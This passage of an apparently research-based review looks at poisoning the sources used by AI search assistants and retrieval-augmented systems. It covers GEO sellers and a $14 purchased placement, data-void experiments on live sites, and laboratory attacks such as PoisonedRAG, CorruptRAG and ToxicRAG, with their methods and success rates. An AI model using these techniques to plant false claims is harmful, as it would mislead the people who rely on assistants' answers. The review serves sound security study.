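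Each of the five pairs involved a different destination and a different combination of platforms, and success meant a single appearance on any of the ten services. These results therefore do not establish that 20 poor posts are as effective as one good one.

The team also tested whether more posts help on a platform that the services already like. It invented six pieces of futuristic equipment and published a different number of articles about each on Sohu:

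| Articles | Citations across ten services | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 61 | 30.5 |
| 5 | 65 | 13 |
| 10 | 80 | 8 |
| 15 | 98 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 128 | 6.4 |

Twenty times as many articles came with 5.3 times as many citations. That figure may overstate the benefit of bulk posting, because one answer can cite several articles and each link counts. The team put five questions per topic to ten services, which makes 50 answers per topic if it asked each question once. A single article would then have appeared in 24 of the 50, so twenty articles could at most have roughly doubled the number of answers affected. Many of the extra links must have gone into answers that already cited one of the posts.

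Grok's citations rose with each increase in volume, while Google's AI search cited posts only on the topics with the fewest articles. ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of the posts at any volume.

The rise may not come from volume alone. Each row of the table concerns a different invention, published at a different time. Differences between topics can be large, since every topic in the ten-topic replication had three posts, yet the number of answers citing them ranged from 0 to 122. Six results in random order would rise perfectly only once in 720 orderings, so luck in the choice of topics probably doesn't explain the whole rise, but the time of publication could have contributed.

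### What sellers charge

Companies already sell this kind of visibility. Liu and colleagues surveyed 13 GEO sellers between January 2025 and March 2026, eight in the Chinese market and five in the English-language market. Advertised entry prices ranged from $280 a year to $1,130 a month for the Chinese sellers and from $29 to $2,500 a month for the English-language sellers. Sellers that disclosed client numbers claimed from five to more than 800 clients. The team did not check whether the services worked.

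Most of these prices are not for planting text. In the team's table of 13 sellers, all offer to write content and ten monitor assistants' answers, but only six, all Chinese, offer to place posts across several platforms. The paper's text gives different totals, including only three sellers that place posts. On either count, the $29 subscription is not a price for placing posts, because none of the English-language sellers in the table advertises that service.

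Chinese reporters have found lower prices for individual articles. 宋 and 王 (2026), in *生成式引擎优化（GEO）是什么？*, write that disreputable sellers flood small websites and personal media accounts with poor or false articles for ten yuan to a few dozen yuan each (roughly $1.50 to several dollars). They also say that a brand recommended in an AI answer may have paid 2,000 yuan (about $280) for its place. A national television programme exposed the trade in March 2026, but in June 北京青年报's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) found sellers still in business, now offering services such as "source management".

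### A $14 purchase

Liu and colleagues also bought a placement. They invented a medical-imaging technique, confirmed that neither the ten services nor three search engines had information on it, and approached a GEO seller as researchers seeking more attention for a publication. The seller offered a $70 self-service plan and management for $140 a year. They chose the cheapest option, $14 for posts aimed at one Chinese service.

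The payment went through at 18:16. By 18:44, the seller had published 13 posts on five Chinese platforms. The team opened each one without logging in to check that it was public. At 19:44, 88 minutes after the payment, Doubao cited one of the posts on Sohu and repeated the invented details.

This is one purchase from one seller, on a topic with no competition. Doubao was also among the services most likely to cite the team's own posts. The result shows that $14 can be enough, but not how often the seller succeeds. The team does not report how many of Doubao's answers repeated the claim, so the cost per repetition is also unknown.

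In the ten-topic replication, planting three posts per topic succeeded for nine of ten invented topics. The purchase and the one-person tests don't provide a success rate. At the seller's price of $1.08 per post, three posts cost $3.24, or $3.60 per successful topic after accounting for the failures. This estimate combines the price from one trial with the success rate from another, and the seller's posts may be worse than the researchers'. A topic also counted as a success with as little as one citation in 210 answers. Getting a claim repeated would cost more for the opinion debate or the keyboard.

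The money also bought access to established accounts with a history of promoting unrelated businesses. Four of the 13 posts appeared on Toutiao, where newcomers cannot publish until they have 1,000 followers. Such barriers may therefore add very little to the price when the seller already has suitable accounts.

Someone who buys posts gives up control over them. The researchers could delete their own trial articles, but they had to ask the seller and the platforms to remove the 13 purchased posts, and they did not assume the posts would disappear.

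## Whether a site's age, indexing and traffic matter

The 40 posts on the Fudan team's own WordPress site may have gone uncited because the site was too new, because search engines had not indexed it or because it had too few visitors. The price of an attack depends on which explanation is right. Submitting a page to a search engine takes minutes, but an attacker who needs a six-year-old domain has to buy one or already own it.

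A site's age is the time since someone registered its domain, and its traffic is the number of visits it receives. Indexing and freshness apply to individual pages. Freshness is the time since a page was published, so a ten-year-old site can have a day-old page.

A site's age, indexing and traffic often go together, but not always. *CRED-1* (2026) is a dataset of 2,672 domains compiled to help counter misinformation. The domains with registration data have a median age of 14 years, but only 26.3% of all the domains rank among the million most popular websites.

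### Fifty-six invented topics on old and new sites

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested some of these properties on the live web. They invented 56 harmless false claims about business, health, law, politics and technology, such as a rule that small aircraft are always red. Before publishing anything, they asked ChatGPT about each topic to confirm that little or no information existed. They then had ChatGPT write one page of 700 to 1,000 words for each claim, with invented names and statistics as markers, and put the pages on three kinds of site:

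- The old site had a domain more than six years old, links from other websites and several pages already in Google's index. It was connected to Google Search Console, Google's tool for site owners, so Google indexed new pages automatically. It held 20 of the pages.
- The submitted new sites were three fresh addresses on GitHub Pages, a free hosting service. The team submitted each of their 21 pages to Google by hand.
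- The unsubmitted new sites were also fresh addresses on GitHub Pages, but the team left search engines to find their 15 pages unaided.

Guerra and colleagues call these arrangements high, medium and low visibility.

Twenty-five days after launch, the researchers asked ChatGPT running GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about all 56 topics. They asked each question in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which produced 504 answers. An attack succeeded if the answer cited the page, listed it among its sources or used its invented content without a link. Of the 156 successful attacks (31%), 144 cited the page, seven only listed it as a source and five used its content without a link.

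The team looked for markers only in answers without a link, so the 31% is close to a citation rate. It is not comparable with the Fudan trial's repetition rates.

Every question also contained the invented term or claim, so the rates apply to people who have already heard the false story and look it up. The experiment did not test general questions about an air show that don't mention red aircraft.

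| Where the page was | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old site | 23 of 60 (38%) | 47 of 60 (78%) | 31 of 60 (52%) | 101 of 180 (56%) |
| New site, submitted to Google | 27 of 63 (43%) | 9 of 63 (14%) | 19 of 63 (30%) | 55 of 189 (29%) |
| New site, not submitted | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 135 |

The unsubmitted pages never appeared. The 135 failures involved only 15 pages, so they are weaker evidence than 135 independent failures would be. If each page had an 18% chance of ever appearing, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the 15 did (0.82 to the power of 15 is 0.05).

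The other two groups look more successful if we count pages instead of answers. Of the 41 pages that Google had indexed, 33 appeared in at least one of their nine answers. One of them, about green jackets at a summit in New Delhi, appeared in all nine.

ChatGPT did five percentage points better on the submitted new pages than on the old site. That difference means little, because each group had only about 20 pages and the two groups covered different topics. But there is no sign that an old domain helped with ChatGPT, and the new pages cost almost nothing to host.

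Most of the old site's advantage in the pooled results comes from Gemini, whose success rate there was more than five times its rate on the submitted new pages. Gemini searches with Google, which has long used links from other websites to rank pages, and only the old site had such links at the start. The links plausibly explain the difference, but the experiment did not test this.

As the table shows, an attacker with only a free new page would have succeeded three times as often with ChatGPT as with Gemini. Guerra and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a user's choice of assistant makes no reliable difference to the risk. Averaged over all the pages, the success rates for the three assistants are similar, at 30–33%, but this average hides the difference for free new pages.

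### Untangling age from indexing

The submitted and unsubmitted pages were both on new GitHub Pages addresses and differed mainly in whether they had been manually submitted. The experiment therefore isolates indexing better than any other factor. Indexing is also the easiest factor for an attacker to change.

The Fudan team's WordPress posts may therefore have failed because they weren't indexed. Stoner's Wikipedia citation gave search engines a link to his new domain, which may have had the same effect as submitting the page.

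The team submitted its pages only to Google, yet ChatGPT used them more than any other assistant did. ChatGPT's search may draw partly on Google's results, or its own crawler may have found the pages some other way. Guerra and colleagues noticed some overlap between the pages ChatGPT retrieved and Google's results for the same query, but they could not tell which search system was responsible.

The experiment cannot show whether age itself matters because, as Guerra and colleagues acknowledge, the old site also had incoming links, other indexed pages, a different host and automatic indexing. A domain registered six years ago and left empty would have the age without the rest, and these results don't show whether it would do any better than a new one. To find out, researchers would have to publish comparable pages on an old domain without links and a new domain with many.

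The three kinds of site also covered different topics, and some topics were much easier than others. After accounting for the type of site and the other factors they studied, Guerra and colleagues attribute nearly 37% of the remaining variation to differences between topics.

The results also come only from day 25. Google indexed the old site's pages and the submitted pages within 48 hours, but AI companies' crawlers did not find the old site's pages until ten days after launch. The researchers then repeated their questions daily until each assistant's results were fairly stable from one day to the next. Germain's hot-dog ranking reached assistants within a day, so waiting is not always necessary.

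The study cost $1,080, or about $19 per page and $33 for each page that appeared at least once. These figures exclude the researchers' time, but they overstate the cash an attacker would need because they cover the whole experiment, not just the publishing.

### Recent events, loaded questions and sceptical users

Guerra and colleagues created their data voids in five ways, which they took from earlier research on search engines. The success rates below come from adding up their results for individual topics:

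| How the team created the data void | Topics | Answers with the page |
|---|---|---|
| A false detail about a recent event | 10 | 44 of 90 (49%) |
| A newly coined term | 11 | 33 of 99 (33%) |
| An old term with a new meaning | 12 | 31 of 108 (29%) |
| An unusual name for a familiar idea | 12 | 29 of 108 (27%) |
| A loaded question that presupposes a conspiracy | 11 | 19 of 99 (19%) |

In the team's statistical model, which adjusts for the kind of site, the assistant, the tone and the subject, only recent events and loaded questions differed reliably from the average. The odds of success were 3.6 times the average for recent events and 0.29 times for loaded questions. Guerra and colleagues suggest that search systems favour new material on current events and that loaded questions may make assistants more cautious, but they tested neither idea.

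Most of the recent events were trade fairs and conferences, which have many small details that no journalist has covered. The team tied one page to the Epstein case, which had very heavy news coverage, and that page appeared in only one of nine answers. One page is weak evidence, but the result fits the idea that breaking news helps an attacker only while reliable pages are scarce.

The way Guerra and colleagues wrote their pages had no detectable effect. They first used questions from an existing search benchmark to look for features that make ChatGPT more likely to retrieve or cite a page. The odds of retrieval were 2.3 times higher for pages with accurate technical terms and 2.1 times higher for pages with statistics, and pages with links to other sources also did better. The team then added five such features to 46 of its own pages and left them out of the other ten, but the pages with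 the features did no better.

This is probably because these features help a page win against competing pages, and a data void has hardly any. If so, the Fudan team's template for attracting citations may have contributed little to the team's success with invented topics. Guerra and colleagues calculate that they can rule out a twofold effect on the odds. But they could have missed a moderate benefit, because only ten pages lacked the features and the topics differed so much.

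Asking sceptically did little to protect users. The page appeared in 34% of answers to excited questions, 31% of answers to neutral ones and 28% of answers to sceptical ones. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Of the 149 answers that cited the page or used its content, 40 (26.8%) expressed some doubt about it, for example by calling the claim unverified. The share was higher for sceptical questions (41%) than for neutral ones (16%). Counting all answers, including those that did not use the page, sceptical questions returned the planted text without a warning 15% of the time and neutral questions 25%. Sceptical wording therefore helped somewhat, though it rarely kept the page out of the answer.

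When the researchers added two phrases from the planted page to each neutral question, the attack's success rate rose from 31% to 39%. People who have picked up more of a false story may therefore be more likely to see an assistant appear to confirm it.

### How popular the cited sites are

Guerra and colleagues did not vary traffic on its own. Other researchers have measured the popularity of the sites that assistants cite, mostly with Tranco. This ranking of the million most popular websites combines several data sources to make it harder to manipulate.

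*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's ordinary results with those of five AI systems on 4,706 queries. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) ran 55,936 queries through six AI search engines and two traditional ones, Google and Bing. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's ordinary results with its AI Overviews and Gemini on 11,500 queries. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) compared ordinary results with AI Overviews on 11,372 queries, simulating searches from 243 countries and territories. It used a list from the network company Cisco, which ranks domains by how often devices look them up, instead of Tranco.

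| Audit | Measure | Ordinary search | AI search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirsten and colleagues | Sites in the top million | Google 89% | AI Overviews 85%; other systems 81–86% |
| Zhang, Ye and colleagues | Median rank (lower means more popular) | Google 746; Bing 2,412 | ChatGPT 713; Perplexity 1,362; Google AI Mode 1,809; Grok 2,507; Gemini 3,805; Copilot 3,912 |
| Grossman and colleagues | Sources in the top 1,000 | Google 37.8% | AI Overviews 36.5%; Gemini 27.9% |
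| Aral and colleagues | Links to the top 1,000 | Fewer | AI Overviews: more |

In three of the four audits, AI search usually cited somewhat less popular sites. The gap is small for AI Overviews, at 1.3 percentage points in one audit and four in another. It is larger for Gemini, at nearly ten points in the audit by Grossman and colleagues.

The gap is also wider at the top of the list. In the same audit, the first source came from one of the 1,000 most popular sites in 52.7% of Google's ordinary results, 40.0% of AI Overviews and 32.6% of Gemini's answers. The first few sources matter most in AI Overviews, which show only three until the reader asks for more.

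Zhang, Ye and colleagues conclude that every AI engine except ChatGPT tends to return less popular domains than traditional search. Their medians support this only in comparison with Google. Perplexity and Google's AI Mode cited more popular sites than Bing, and Grok was close to Bing. Only Gemini and Copilot cited clearly less popular sites than both Google and Bing. The gap between Google and Bing is larger than the gap between Google and several of the AI engines, so the conclusion depends heavily on which search engine is the baseline.

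Aral and colleagues found the opposite for AI Overviews, which linked more often to the top 1,000 sites and less often to all the others. But they also report in their supplementary material that 23.3% of the domains in AI Overviews were missing from Cisco's list, compared with 21.2% of those in ordinary results, and they put missing domains in the least popular group. The two results may be based on different counting methods, such as counting each domain once or averaging over queries. A gap of a few percentage points could easily change direction with a different popularity list, set of queries or group of countries.

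A median rank can also mislead because it leaves out unranked sites. When Kirsten and colleagues made searching optional for GPT-4o, 19% of the sites it cited were outside Tranco's top million, the highest share of any system. Yet the median rank of the other sites it cited was 1,124, compared with 2,352 for Google's ordinary results. Its citations leaned towards both very popular and very obscure sites. The share of unranked sites is more relevant to an attacker than the median, because a planted page on a new domain would start outside the list.

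Some of the gap exists because publishers opt out, not because AI systems favor obscure sites. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers, including the New York Times, the BBC and Reuters, that Gemini never cited. All of them block the crawler setting that lets Gemini use their content. Each publisher that opts out leaves more room in the answers for other sources, including planted text.

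### Newer pages

Assistants often cite fairly recent pages. In the Chinese services that Zhen and colleagues studied, the median cited page was 18 days old for highly time-sensitive questions and 101 days old for questions where time mattered little. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026) reports higher medians, from 5.1 months for Claude to 8.0 months for ChatGPT. These medians are based on the 101,063 observations with usable dates, a small part of the study's two million citations.

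*Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared assistants with Google's ordinary search on 100 ranking questions about consumer electronics and 100 about cars. For electronics, the median page was 62 days old for Claude, 80 for GPT-4o, 90 for Perplexity and 130 for Google. For cars, the assistants' medians ranged from 148 to 217 days, and Google's was 493.

Missing dates make these gaps uncertain. In electronics, Chen and colleagues could date 93% of Claude's pages but only 62% of Google's. For cars, they could date 44% of Google's. If the undated pages tend to be newer than the dated ones, Google's results are newer overall than the dated pages suggest.

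Such figures also don't prove that assistants prefer new pages, because most pages about last week's news are new anyway. Zhen and colleagues partly controlled for differences between websites by comparing pages from the same domain. Pages cited for highly time-sensitive questions were still about 45 days newer on average than those cited for questions where time mattered little. They also found that the difference arose in which pages the services retrieved and cited, not in the order of citations within an answer.

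Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested the preference for recent content by changing only the dates. Some search systems use a language model as a reranker, which sorts passages by relevance after a first search has found them. Fang and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, sort 100 passages for each of 129 test questions. They then gave every passage an invented publication date, starting at 1926 for the top passage and rising by one year per rank to 2025 for the last, and had the models sort the passages again.

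All seven models moved newer-looking passages up the ranking. The top ten passages became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer on average, depending on the model and the set of questions, and one passage moved by 95 places. The effect was generally smaller in larger models.

This was still a modest change. Sorting purely by date would have made the top ten 90 years newer, so other things, presumably relevance, affected the models' rankings far more. The top ten also began with the oldest possible dates, so even a random reshuffle would have made it newer. Places 11 to 20 are better evidence because their average date could have moved in either direction, and it mostly became newer too.

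Fang and colleagues also had four open models choose between two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. They then dated the preferred passage 1980 and the other 2025. This reversed up to 25% of the choices on average, depending on the model.

Such large differences in age are rare in practice. A planted page usually competes with pages a few months or years older, and the experiment does not show how much a gap of that size would help. It also used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, attackers get any advantage from a recent date for free, since they can write one on the page themselves.

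An article's age appears to have a weak effect on its rank in ordinary search. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) found that higher-ranked news articles were newer on average, but a statistical model that included both age and popularity explained only 2.4% of the variation.

A page on a new site is fresh, but the site has no history and probably no incoming links. Guerra and colleagues' most successful pages were new pages on an old site, so they may have benefited from both freshness and the site's age. A new post on an established platform has the same combination, and an attacker can publish there without owning an old domain. The combination may partly explain why posts on often-cited platforms beat their matched counterparts in the Fudan team's five comparisons.

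Google seems to limit AI answers on the newest subjects. Grossman and colleagues found AI Overviews on only 8.1% of trending queries, compared with 51.5% of a representative sample of real queries. The share was 4.8% for queries that had started trending in the past five days and 12.7% for older ones. They suggest this may be a deliberate safeguard. If so, the false details about recent events that succeeded in Guerra and colleagues' test of Gemini may not succeed in AI Overviews.

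The safeguard, if it is one, sometimes fails. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, an AI Overview stated that Paul had won. Of the several sources it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account made that claim.

### From cited sites to planted pages

The audits of popularity and freshness cannot show how well a planted page would do, because they start from pages that assistants cited. Estimating an attacker's chances would require data on published pages, including those that no assistant ever cites.

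Suppose 500 obscure sites and 20 popular ones each have a page on some question, and an assistant cites two of the obscure pages and eight of the popular ones. An obscure page had a 0.4% chance of being cited, compared with 40% for a popular page. Obscure sites still received 20% of the citations, which might encourage an attacker more than it should.

Audits can also make planting content look harder than it is. Popularity lists rank whole websites, so an audit that uses them counts a citation of a newcomer's post on Reddit or Sohu as a citation of a popular site. Even Guerra and colleagues' new pages on GitHub Pages could count as popular, depending on how the audit treats addresses on a shared host.

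The questions differ as well. Auditors mostly use questions that many existing pages can answer, so an assistant that favours popular sites can find one to cite. In a data void, there may be no popular page to cite. The same assistant could therefore cite well-known sites in nearly every audit and still repeat an unknown site's claim about a weedkiller that no other site mentions.

Two other findings suggest that a planted page does not have to look like a leading search result. Kirsten and colleagues found that 53% of the domains in AI Overviews were missing from Google's top ten ordinary results for the same query, and 27% were missing from the top 100. In *Synthetic Sources?*, a detection tool classified as AI-generated about 16% of the pages that four AI search engines cited. Being machine-written evidently does not keep a page out of an answer, and Guerra and colleagues used ChatGPT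 to write all 56 of their pages.

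## Laboratory attacks on a fixed document collection

In the live tests, nobody outside the companies could see which pages an assistant had fetched. Laboratory researchers build the whole system themselves, add planted texts to a fixed document collection, and record everything the model receives. They can therefore tell whether an attack failed because the search missed the planted text or because the model received the text but did not repeat its claim. Because the researchers add the texts themselves, these experiments do not test how hard it is for an attacker to get a text into the collection.

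### How dense retrieval picks passages

Many RAG systems use dense retrieval. A neural network called an encoder turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for the question. The system scores each passage by how similar its embedding is to the question's, then gives the model the *k* passages with the highest scores. A common score is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results:

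score(q, p) = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

Another common score, cosine similarity, also divides by the lengths of the two embeddings, so a passage can't win merely by having large numbers.

This invented example uses embeddings of two numbers, though real ones contain hundreds. Someone asks how long a dog should stay off a treated lawn. The question's embedding is (0.80, 0.60), and the system retrieves two passages (*k* = 2).

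| Passage | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Planted page: dogs can return at once | (0.88, 0.47) | 0.99 |
| Vet's advice | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.96 |
| Weedkiller label | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 |
| Lawnmower review | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.80 |

The vet's advice, for example, scores 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.96. Before the attack, the model receives the vet's advice and the label. Afterwards, it receives the planted page and the vet's advice but not the label, even though nobody changed the label.

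The score measures how closely a passage matches the question, not whether the passage is true. The planted page only has to score higher than the few other passages on dogs and treated lawns, so a million extra passages about other subjects would make no difference.

### The two conditions in PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions for a planted text to succeed. The retrieval condition, which corresponds to exposure, is that the text is among the top *k* retrieved for the target question. The generation condition, which corresponds to repetition after exposure, is that the text leads the model to the attacker's chosen answer once the model reads it.

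The conditions can conflict, because a copy of the question matches it perfectly but contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts. A language model wrote a passage of about 30 words supporting the false answer, and they had it try again if the passage failed to produce that answer in a test. This took between one and three attempts on average. The other part, which secures retrieval, depends on what the attacker knows:

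- In the black-box form, the attacker has no access to the retriever and simply uses the target question.
- In the white-box form, the attacker has a copy of the retriever and changes words until the text scores as high as possible.

In both forms, the attacker can add texts but cannot read the collection or query the model that answers.

The researchers tested 100 factual questions on each of three collections: Natural Questions (2.7 million texts), HotpotQA (5.2 million) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million). They planted five texts per question and set *k* to five. The black-box form made Google's PaLM 2 model give the false answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. The white-box form, in which the attacker knows the retriever, did no better, at 97%, 94% and 90%.

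Each condition was necessary. On Natural Questions, planting only copies of the question filled all five places but produced the false answer just 3% of the time. Planting the false passages without the question succeeded 69% of the time, because the retriever missed many of them.

The main results are weak evidence of how a model weighs true sources against false ones, because nearly everything the model read was planted. With five planted texts for each question and five passages retrieved, about 96% of the passages on Natural Questions were planted. When Zou and colleagues raised the number of retrieved passages to 50 on HotpotQA, planted texts made up about a tenth of them and the attack's success rate fell to 41%. These figures come from an earlier generation of models, including PaLM 2, which Google has since withdrawn.

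### Attacks with one text per question

Later researchers tried to make the attack work with a single text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents CorruptRAG, in which the attacker writes that the correct answer is out of date. This requires knowing the correct answer, which is easy to look up. In *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker also describes invented events that made the old answer obsolete and says that several authorities have adopted the new one.

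Both teams used 100 questions from each of the same three benchmarks, planted one text per question and retrieved five passages. Both also tested earlier attacks under the same limit:

| Attack | Tested by | Clean texts in the collection | Models | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG | Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 2.7–8.8 million | Four GPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | 84–98% |
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 2.7–8.8 million | Same | 52–83% |
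| ToxicRAG | Lu and colleagues | 115–9,139 | Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, with 4–8 billion parameters | 61–91% |
| CorruptRAG | Lu and colleagues | 115–9,139 | Same | 28–77% |

CorruptRAG seems to do better because it addresses the true passages directly. It succeeded about as often with 30 retrieved passages as with five. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues added five true texts per question and retrieved ten passages, PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 69% to 14%, while CorruptRAG's fell from 97% to about 80%.

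ToxicRAG's planted texts had much less competition for retrieval. In their main test, Lu and colleagues searched only the passages that the benchmarks mark as relevant to the chosen questions, plus their 100 planted texts, instead of the full collections. On Natural Questions, this left 115–127 clean passages, so nearly half of the collection was planted. Planted texts made up 47% of the retrieved passages, or on average more than two of the five retrieved for each question, although only one had been written for that question.

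Success was lowest on MS-MARCO, which had the most clean passages. There, at least one planted text reached the top five for 66% of the questions, and the attack succeeded on 61–63%. If the model gave the false answer only when it received a planted text, the attack worked in at least 92% of those cases. Most of the failures on MS-MARCO would then have occurred because no planted text reached the top five.

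The ranking of the attacks is uncertain. ToxicRAG beat its best rival by 0 to 11 percentage points, but each figure comes from one run, and the attacks may have been tested on different questions. ToxicRAG's success rate for Llama 3 on Natural Questions is 88% in the main comparison but 71% in a later test of retrievers with apparently identical settings, and that 17-point gap is larger than any of its leads over the best rival.

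### Attacks that cover many questions

All these attacks need at least one new text for each question, so misleading people on 100 topics takes at least 100 texts. The attacks have little effect on other questions, which makes them hard to notice. In the black-box form of the PoisonedRAG attack, planted texts reached the top five results for only 0.3% of 1,000 other questions and changed none of the answers.

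*RevPRAG* (2024) describes an earlier, broader attack by Zhong and colleagues (2023), in which the attacker adjusts a text piece by piece until it resembles a whole set of sample questions. The text ends up mostly gibberish, so it can fill the search results without conveying a claim. When Zou and colleagues adapted the method to their own target questions, the retriever selected nearly all of the planted texts, but only 1–3% of answers contained the false claim.

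Other attacks take effect whenever a question contains a chosen trigger, such as a company's name. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested three of them with GPT-4o-mini, counting an attack as successful if the system refused to answer. On Natural Questions, AgentPoison succeeded 99% of the time, BadRAG 35% and Phantom 0%. Such an attack could stop an assistant from answering questions about a topic, but it doesn't spread a false claim. It also requires access to the retriever's parameters, which the black-box attacks don't need.

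### More true texts

Zhang, Xin and colleagues also repeated the older attacks. PoisonedRAG's black-box form succeeded on 62% of questions from Natural Questions when they used GPT-4o-mini, compared with 97% in the original study, which used PaLM 2. They attribute the difference to the change of model.

They then added more texts containing the correct answer, in two stages:

| Collection | Attack | Original | More true texts | Many more true texts |
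|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Natural Questions | CorruptRAG | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| HotpotQA | PoisonedRAG | 81% | 20% | 5% |
| HotpotQA | CorruptRAG | 99% | 47% | 12% |
| MS-MARCO | PoisonedRAG | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| MS-MARCO | CorruptRAG | 96% | 66% | 44% |

The CorruptRAG rows show the version in which a language model rewrites the planted text. The retrieval scores in these rows imply about five planted texts per question, so they do not measure the one-text attack.

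The fall occurred because, for most of the original questions, only one passage in the top five had the correct answer, and planted texts easily took the other places. In the largest version of Natural Questions, only about one of PoisonedRAG's five texts still reached the top five. The standard benchmarks therefore resemble data voids more than their millions of documents suggest. This result fits the Fudan trial, where the attack worked far better on the invented concept than on the programmer debate.

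Retrieving more passages helps against these attacks only if some of the extra passages are correct. On the original Natural Questions, most attacks succeeded about as often when *k*, the number of passages retrieved, was larger, because the extra passages were mostly irrelevant. In the expanded collections, a larger *k* brought in more planted texts but also more correct ones, and most attacks did not succeed more often.

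### Hybrid search

Many systems combine dense retrieval with BM25, a standard formula that scores a document by how many of the query's words it contains, giving rare words more weight. The results of two recent studies of this hybrid search seem to conflict.

In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) planted pairs of texts among 67,941 posts from a computer-security forum. Software had tuned the texts to match a target question's embedding, and an attack counted as successful only if both texts ranked in the top five results. Of 50 attacks, 19 (38%) succeeded against dense retrieval alone, and none succeeded against hybrid search.

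Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, found that hybrid search offered almost no protection. They planted texts that repeated the target question into two collections, one of 5,183 scientific documents and one of 3,633 nutrition and medical documents. A single planted text per question reached the top ten results for 100% of questions in the first collection and 89% in the second. The researchers measured only whether the planted texts were retrieved, not whether an assistant repeated them.

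The difference probably comes from the attacks. Thornton's tuned texts matched the question's meaning but shared few of its words, so BM25 ranked them low. A text that repeats the whole question scores well on both meaning and shared words, and takes no technical skill to write. Hybrid search may therefore stop a sophisticated attack like Thornton's but not this simpler one.

Thornton also tuned texts for both kinds of search at once, and 20–44% of these attacks got past the hybrid system. That test used a sample of only 2,000 documents, so comparing its results with the earlier 38% doesn't show how much harder hybrid search makes an attack.

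### Newer models

A model may reject a planted text even after search retrieves it. Thornton gave five models planted instructions for harmful acts, such as getting around a company's login checks. GPT-5.3 passed on the instructions in seven of 15 scenarios and Llama 4 in 14. Safety training can make a model refuse such requests. A false answer about a lawn or a keyboard would not trigger the same refusal, so these figures may be a poor guide to ordinary planted claims.

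*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) tested whether 13 models would endorse claims from manipulated web pages, with 264 attacked cases for each model. Claude Sonnet endorsed the claim in none of its cases, GPT-5.4-mini in two, and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano in 17 (6.4%).

A strong model did much worse in another experiment, *The Synthetic Web* (2026). Agents searched an artificial internet into which the researchers had placed one plausible false article. When that article was the top search result, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though the model could search for true articles without limit.

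One possible explanation, which neither study tested directly, is background knowledge. The artificial internet was designed so that a model could not have learned the answers in training, which left GPT-5 with only the search results. On real subjects such as health, a model can compare a strange claim with what it already learned. If this explanation is right, better models will resist false claims on familiar topics but remain vulnerable on new products, local businesses and recent events.

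### Salesforce's search-agent test

Salesforce's research blog post *Poisoning the Well* reports how much the success rate depends on exposure. The researchers used 641 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark whose questions list several clues and require a chain of searches. For each question, they took a wrong answer that another AI model had given and had a language model write a document supporting it. They tested two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b.

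In the controlled condition, the researchers forced the planted document into the results of one of the agent's first five searches. About 80% of the answers then matched the planted one exactly. The agents also searched less and reported more confidence, even when they found nothing to support the claim.

In the more realistic condition, the researchers mixed the planted documents with more than 100,000 clean ones and searched the collection with BM25. The larger model gave the planted answer to 22.9% of the questions.

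The drop comes mainly from retrieval. The 80% rate applies when the agent is guaranteed to see the planted document, while the 22.9% also counts questions for which the agent never found it. If the larger model still repeated the claim 80% of the time after seeing the document, the agents found it for about 29% of the questions (0.229 ÷ 0.80). This is a rough estimate because Salesforce does not report the exposure rate. A low rate is plausible because an agent searches for a few clues at a time, and BM25 may find other documents that match those words better.

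Salesforce also tried a less specific attack, with three documents per question, each about one fact. It succeeded 18.5% of the time with the larger model. The researchers took the three facts from the question itself, although the post describes the attacker as not knowing what users will ask.

The benchmark's difficulty probably helped the attacker. Without any planted documents, the larger model answered only 21.9% of the questions correctly, so the attacker often did not have to displace a correct answer.

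### Who can write to the collection

The main objection to these studies is that they skip the hardest part of an attack. The researchers add texts directly to the collection, and they usually know the exact question too. Lu and colleagues say their test does not cover whether a real system would allow such access.

How realistic the assumption is depends on the system:

- **Shared wikis.** In a company whose assistant searches an internal wiki, any employee with editing rights can add a page. So can an outsider who takes over one employee's account.
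- **Support tickets.** If an assistant searches past tickets to help with new ones, customers write part of its collection as a matter of course. An attacker would only have to submit a ticket, although staff might edit or delete it before the system stores it.
- **Crawled indexes.** Anyone can publish a web page, but assistants may never find it, as with the pages that Guerra and colleagues did not submit to Google.
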